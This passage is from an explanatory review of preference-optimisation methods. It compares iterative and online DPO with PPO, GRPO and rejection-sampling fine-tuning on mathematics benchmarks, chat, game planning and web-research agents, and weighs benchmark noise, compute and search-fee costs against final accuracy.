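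| PPO-Zero | Base model | 79.4 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 62.5 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| DPO-Zero | Base model | 76.8 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 62.5 | 26.7 | 47.0 |
| RAFT-Zero | Base model | 77.6 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| None | Fine-tuned model | 73.2 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| DPO | Fine-tuned model | 84.4 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 62.5 | 30.0 | 51.8 |

PPO and the second DPO model both averaged 51.8, but the comparison favors DPO. The DPO model started from supervised fine-tuning, which by itself had raised the average from 30.2 to 44.4, and PPO was not run from the same fine-tuned model. When both methods started from the base model, DPO finished 4.8 points below PPO.

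AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which PPO solved 13 and DPO solved eight. That gap accounts for 3.3 points of PPO's 4.8-point average lead over DPO. AMC has 40 problems, so it is almost as noisy. On the other three tests, PPO averages 51.1, DPO 48.5 and RAFT 48.9. PPO's lead over DPO shrinks to 2.6 points, and DPO no longer leads RAFT, the simpler method.

The trial held the starting model and the source of the prompts constant, so it is the most direct comparison of iterative DPO with PPO on mathematics described here. RLHFlow's model card gives no sample counts or training times, so readers cannot tell from it which method was more efficient. RLHFlow nevertheless describes iterative DPO as comparable to PPO, which is generous to the version that started from the base model.

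### Comparable scores on less hardware

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, made the strongest claim for efficiency. They also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained their model, DPO-VP, for six rounds on pairs of correct and wrong answers to about 8,000 of the harder MATH training problems. Progress nearly stopped after the third round, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2 to get more varied answers, and reported further gains.

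The introduction gives DPO-VP an average of 48.2 on the same five tests, compared with 48.8 for SimpleRL-Zero, 47.7 for PURE-VR and 47.0 for DPO-R1-Zero. But in the paper's results table, SimpleRL-Zero has 46.9, and SimpleRL-Zoo, a later model from the same project, has 48.7. DPO-R1-Zero is RLHFlow's DPO-Zero under another name, with identical scores on every test.

| Model | Method | Training problems | Hardware | Average, five tests | Average without AMC and AIME |
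|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-VP | Iterative DPO | 8,000 | 4 A800s, about a day | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | PPO | 8,000 | 32 H100s, 1.5 days | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | PPO | Not listed | Not listed | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 8 A100s, 1 day | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| GRPO-Zero | GRPO | Not listed | Not listed | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO | 200,000 | Not listed | 47.0 | 48.5 |

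DPO-VP ranks near the top because of AMC, where it solved 27 of 40 problems and the reinforcement learning models solved between 22 and 24. Without the two small contests, it is level with SimpleRL-Zero and GRPO-Zero and about four points behind SimpleRL-Zoo and PURE-VR. The largest gap is on MATH500, where DPO-VP scored 74.8 and PURE-VR scored 79.8.

Differences in evaluation settings also add uncertainty. Tu and colleagues report a MATH500 score of 64.8 for the untrained base model, while RLHFlow reports 52.4. The two groups' averages for the official instruction-tuned version are 47.5 and 43.8, a larger gap than most of those between the trained models. Since DPO-R1-Zero has the same scores in both sources, at least one row of the table probably came from a different evaluation setup than the others.

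DPO-VP, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR started from the same base model and trained on the same problems. They differed in the number of sampled answers and the amount of computation, and the experiment was meant to show that DPO needs less of both. SimpleRL-Zero used 48 GPU-days on a faster chip, at least twelve times as many as DPO-VP. PURE-VR used eight GPU-days, two to four times as many as DPO-VP, but did better on the larger tests.

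The result may also depend on the base model. In an earlier experiment, one round of DPO with the best way of choosing pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 64.0. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose only from 25.4 to 26.5. Tu and colleagues conclude that the gain from DPO depends strongly on how capable the base model is.

### Equal numbers of samples

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler relative of iterative DPO, under a fixed sampling budget. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers, keeps the correct ones, and trains the model to imitate them, which resembles DPO without the rejected responses. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was a synthetic counting problem with one whole-number answer.

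Both methods worked from the same 100 prompts and could sample 19,200 answers:

- For rejection sampling, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model before training. A search over 27 runs then picked the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.
- GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight fresh answers to each. It used settings from earlier work without any search.

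Chaudhry repeated the comparison on 100 easy prompts, on a mixture of difficulties, and on the 73 prompts in the mixture that the base model sometimes got right. Accuracy on 300 test problems was 67.3% before training. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Sometimes-solved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
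| Rejection sampling, three rounds | | | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts and 9.2 on the mixed ones, where the two methods had equal budgets. The gap was similar on the third set, at 10.9 points, although rejection sampling had only 14,016 answers there. Three rounds of fresh samples from the latest model narrowed that gap by 3.2 points. Removing the 27 prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong changed GRPO's result by only a point, as expected, since GRPO already ignores such groups.

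Several advantages of GRPO contributed to the remaining 7.7 points. It refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, learned from wrong answers, and drew more samples on this set of prompts. Iterative DPO would also learn from wrong answers, and online DPO would do so while refreshing its samples frequently. Chaudhry did not train a DPO model, so it is unknown how much of the gap either method would close. Among the RLHFlow models, DPO, which also trains on wrong answers, averaged 2.6 points more than RAFT, but its whole lead came from the two small contests.

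DPO might also have avoided one weakness of the rejection-sampling arm. The base model rarely solved hard problems, so only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers on the mixed prompts came from them, and the fine-tuning data consisted mostly of easy problems. A DPO recipe with one pair per prompt would give a hard problem the same influence as an easy one, if the model solved it at least once. GRPO's gains came mainly from the hard problems.

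The experiment covers only one synthetic task and one small model. GRPO's longer answers often hit the length cap on the hardest test set, so Chaudhry draws no conclusions from that set. On the main test, GRPO still led when every truncated GRPO answer was counted as wrong and every truncated answer from the other methods as right.

### Chat, planning and research agents

Chat training has no answer checker, so a reward model usually scores the responses. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with on-policy DPO, PPO and GRPO under the same reward model, using about 7,500 real user requests. They mainly tested whether writing out its reasoning before answering makes a model a better assistant. They compared every reasoning model with one trained the same way without reasoning, and the reasoning models did better with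 all three algorithms.

GRPO gave the best overall results, so Bhaskar and colleagues based their analysis on the GRPO models and put the scores for the other two algorithms in an appendix. The comparison is useful because the DPO pairs came from the policy being trained, and all three algorithms used the same reward model and prompts. But the experiment was designed to isolate the effect of reasoning and varied the algorithm as a check on robustness, so the algorithms may not have had equal sampling budgets or equally careful tuning.

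DPO outperformed GRPO in a study of planning. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write plans for a PPO-trained agent in a simplified, Minecraft-like game. They scored each plan by the share of the agent's attempts that succeeded, then fine-tuned the planner on pairs of better and worse plans. The agent succeeded 21% of the time on validation instructions with DPO, 18% with GRPO and 11% with the original planner. The number of instructions it never solved fell from 234 to 166 with DPO and to 175 with GRPO.

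Volovikova and colleagues suggest that GRPO suffered because rewards vary widely between instructions, while DPO only has to rank plans for the same instruction. But the standard GRPO advantage already removes such differences, so multiplying the rewards of every plan for one instruction by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. They report one result for each method and don't give the GRPO settings for the comparison, so a poorly tuned GRPO run could also explain the three-point gap. The DPO pairs came from a pool of plans that the model wrote in the first cycle, so the procedure is closer to repeated training on a fixed pool than to online DPO.

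PPO and GRPO, however, beat DPO when the policy was a small controller that configures an AI agent. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026), PPO reached 85.7% on GSM8K, GRPO 81.2% and DPO 79.8%. DPO also needed three times as many trial runs, because every comparison required more than one configuration, and its labels were unreliable when two configurations earned similar rewards. This policy does not write text, so the result has limited relevance to language models, but it does show that DPO does not save samples if a project has to collect extra ones to build pairs.

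Samples are especially expensive for research agents, which search the web many times before answering. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO in *OffSeeker*, fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that the search fees for two published systems trained with online reinforcement learning exceeded $2,900 and $4,300.

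Zhou and colleagues instead used one round of offline DPO. After supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 successful searches, the model attempted each task several times, and a strong language model graded the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. DPO improved the fine-tuned model by 1.0 to 3.9 points on all six benchmarks.

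Zhou and colleagues put the search fees of this training at zero, but the pairs were not free to produce. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 complete attempts, which presumably used the same search tools. Anyone can reuse the released dataset without repeating those searches, while every new GRPO run has to search again.

WebExplorer-8B, OffSeeker's closest rival of the same size, was trained with reinforcement learning. It scored higher on three of the six benchmarks, including a Chinese web-search test (31.8 to 26.6), and OffSeeker scored higher on the other three. The agents also differ in their data and in much else, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues did not complete a GRPO run from their own fine-tuned model, which would have shown what GRPO gains from the extra resources it uses.

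Their results for other systems give only weak, conflicting evidence. Reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese test, while DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, went from 15.7 to 15.1.

### Cost against final quality

The efficiency argument for DPO rests on memory and sampling. DPO uses less memory than PPO because it needs no value model, but GRPO doesn't need one either. When a rule labels the responses and there is no KL penalty, as in Chaudhry's runs, GRPO keeps only the policy in memory, while online DPO also needs the reference model.

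How much sampling DPO saves depends on how often developers refresh the pairs. With four GPUs, each round of DPO-VP took 2 to 2.5 hours to sample and one hour to train, so even this low-compute recipe spent most of its time generating text. Iterative DPO uses less compute only because it takes many gradient steps on each batch of samples. Online DPO loses that advantage because it samples at every step, and its sampling takes about as much compute as GRPO's. The published arguments that DPO needs little compute all concern the iterative or offline forms.

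Some evidence suggests that DPO stops improving at a lower level than PPO or GRPO. PPO beat iterative DPO from the same base model in the RLHFlow trial, and GRPO beat on-policy DPO on chat in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments. Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO lacks exploration and the potential for sustained improvement in large-scale, long-term training. They base this judgment on their experience and did not run a long reinforcement learning baseline, but their scores had nearly leveled off after three rounds, like most of the series in earlier sections.

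The worked prompt suggests why a gap between DPO and GRPO might open late in training. DPO's gradient fades on distinctions the policy has already learned, and its samples become outdated within a round, while GRPO keeps updating the policy on fresh samples. Exploration is a less convincing explanation. When Chaudhry gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

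DPO did much the same in Tu and colleagues' single-round experiment. The best variant raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 64.2% to 75.8%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 87.8% to 88.8%. Neither method seems to have taught its model many new kinds of solution, so if GRPO reaches a higher final accuracy, it probably does so by continuing the same sharpening for longer.

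Iterative DPO therefore looks like a reasonable first choice for a developer with few GPUs and tasks whose answers can be checked, though the hardware figures make reinforcement learning look worse than it is. PURE-VR used two to four times as many GPU-days as DPO-VP but scored nearly four points higher on the three larger tests, and many teams would accept that tradeoff. Reusing samples matters more when each attempt costs money, as with research agents, and a few points of final quality may not justify thousands of dollars in search fees for every run.
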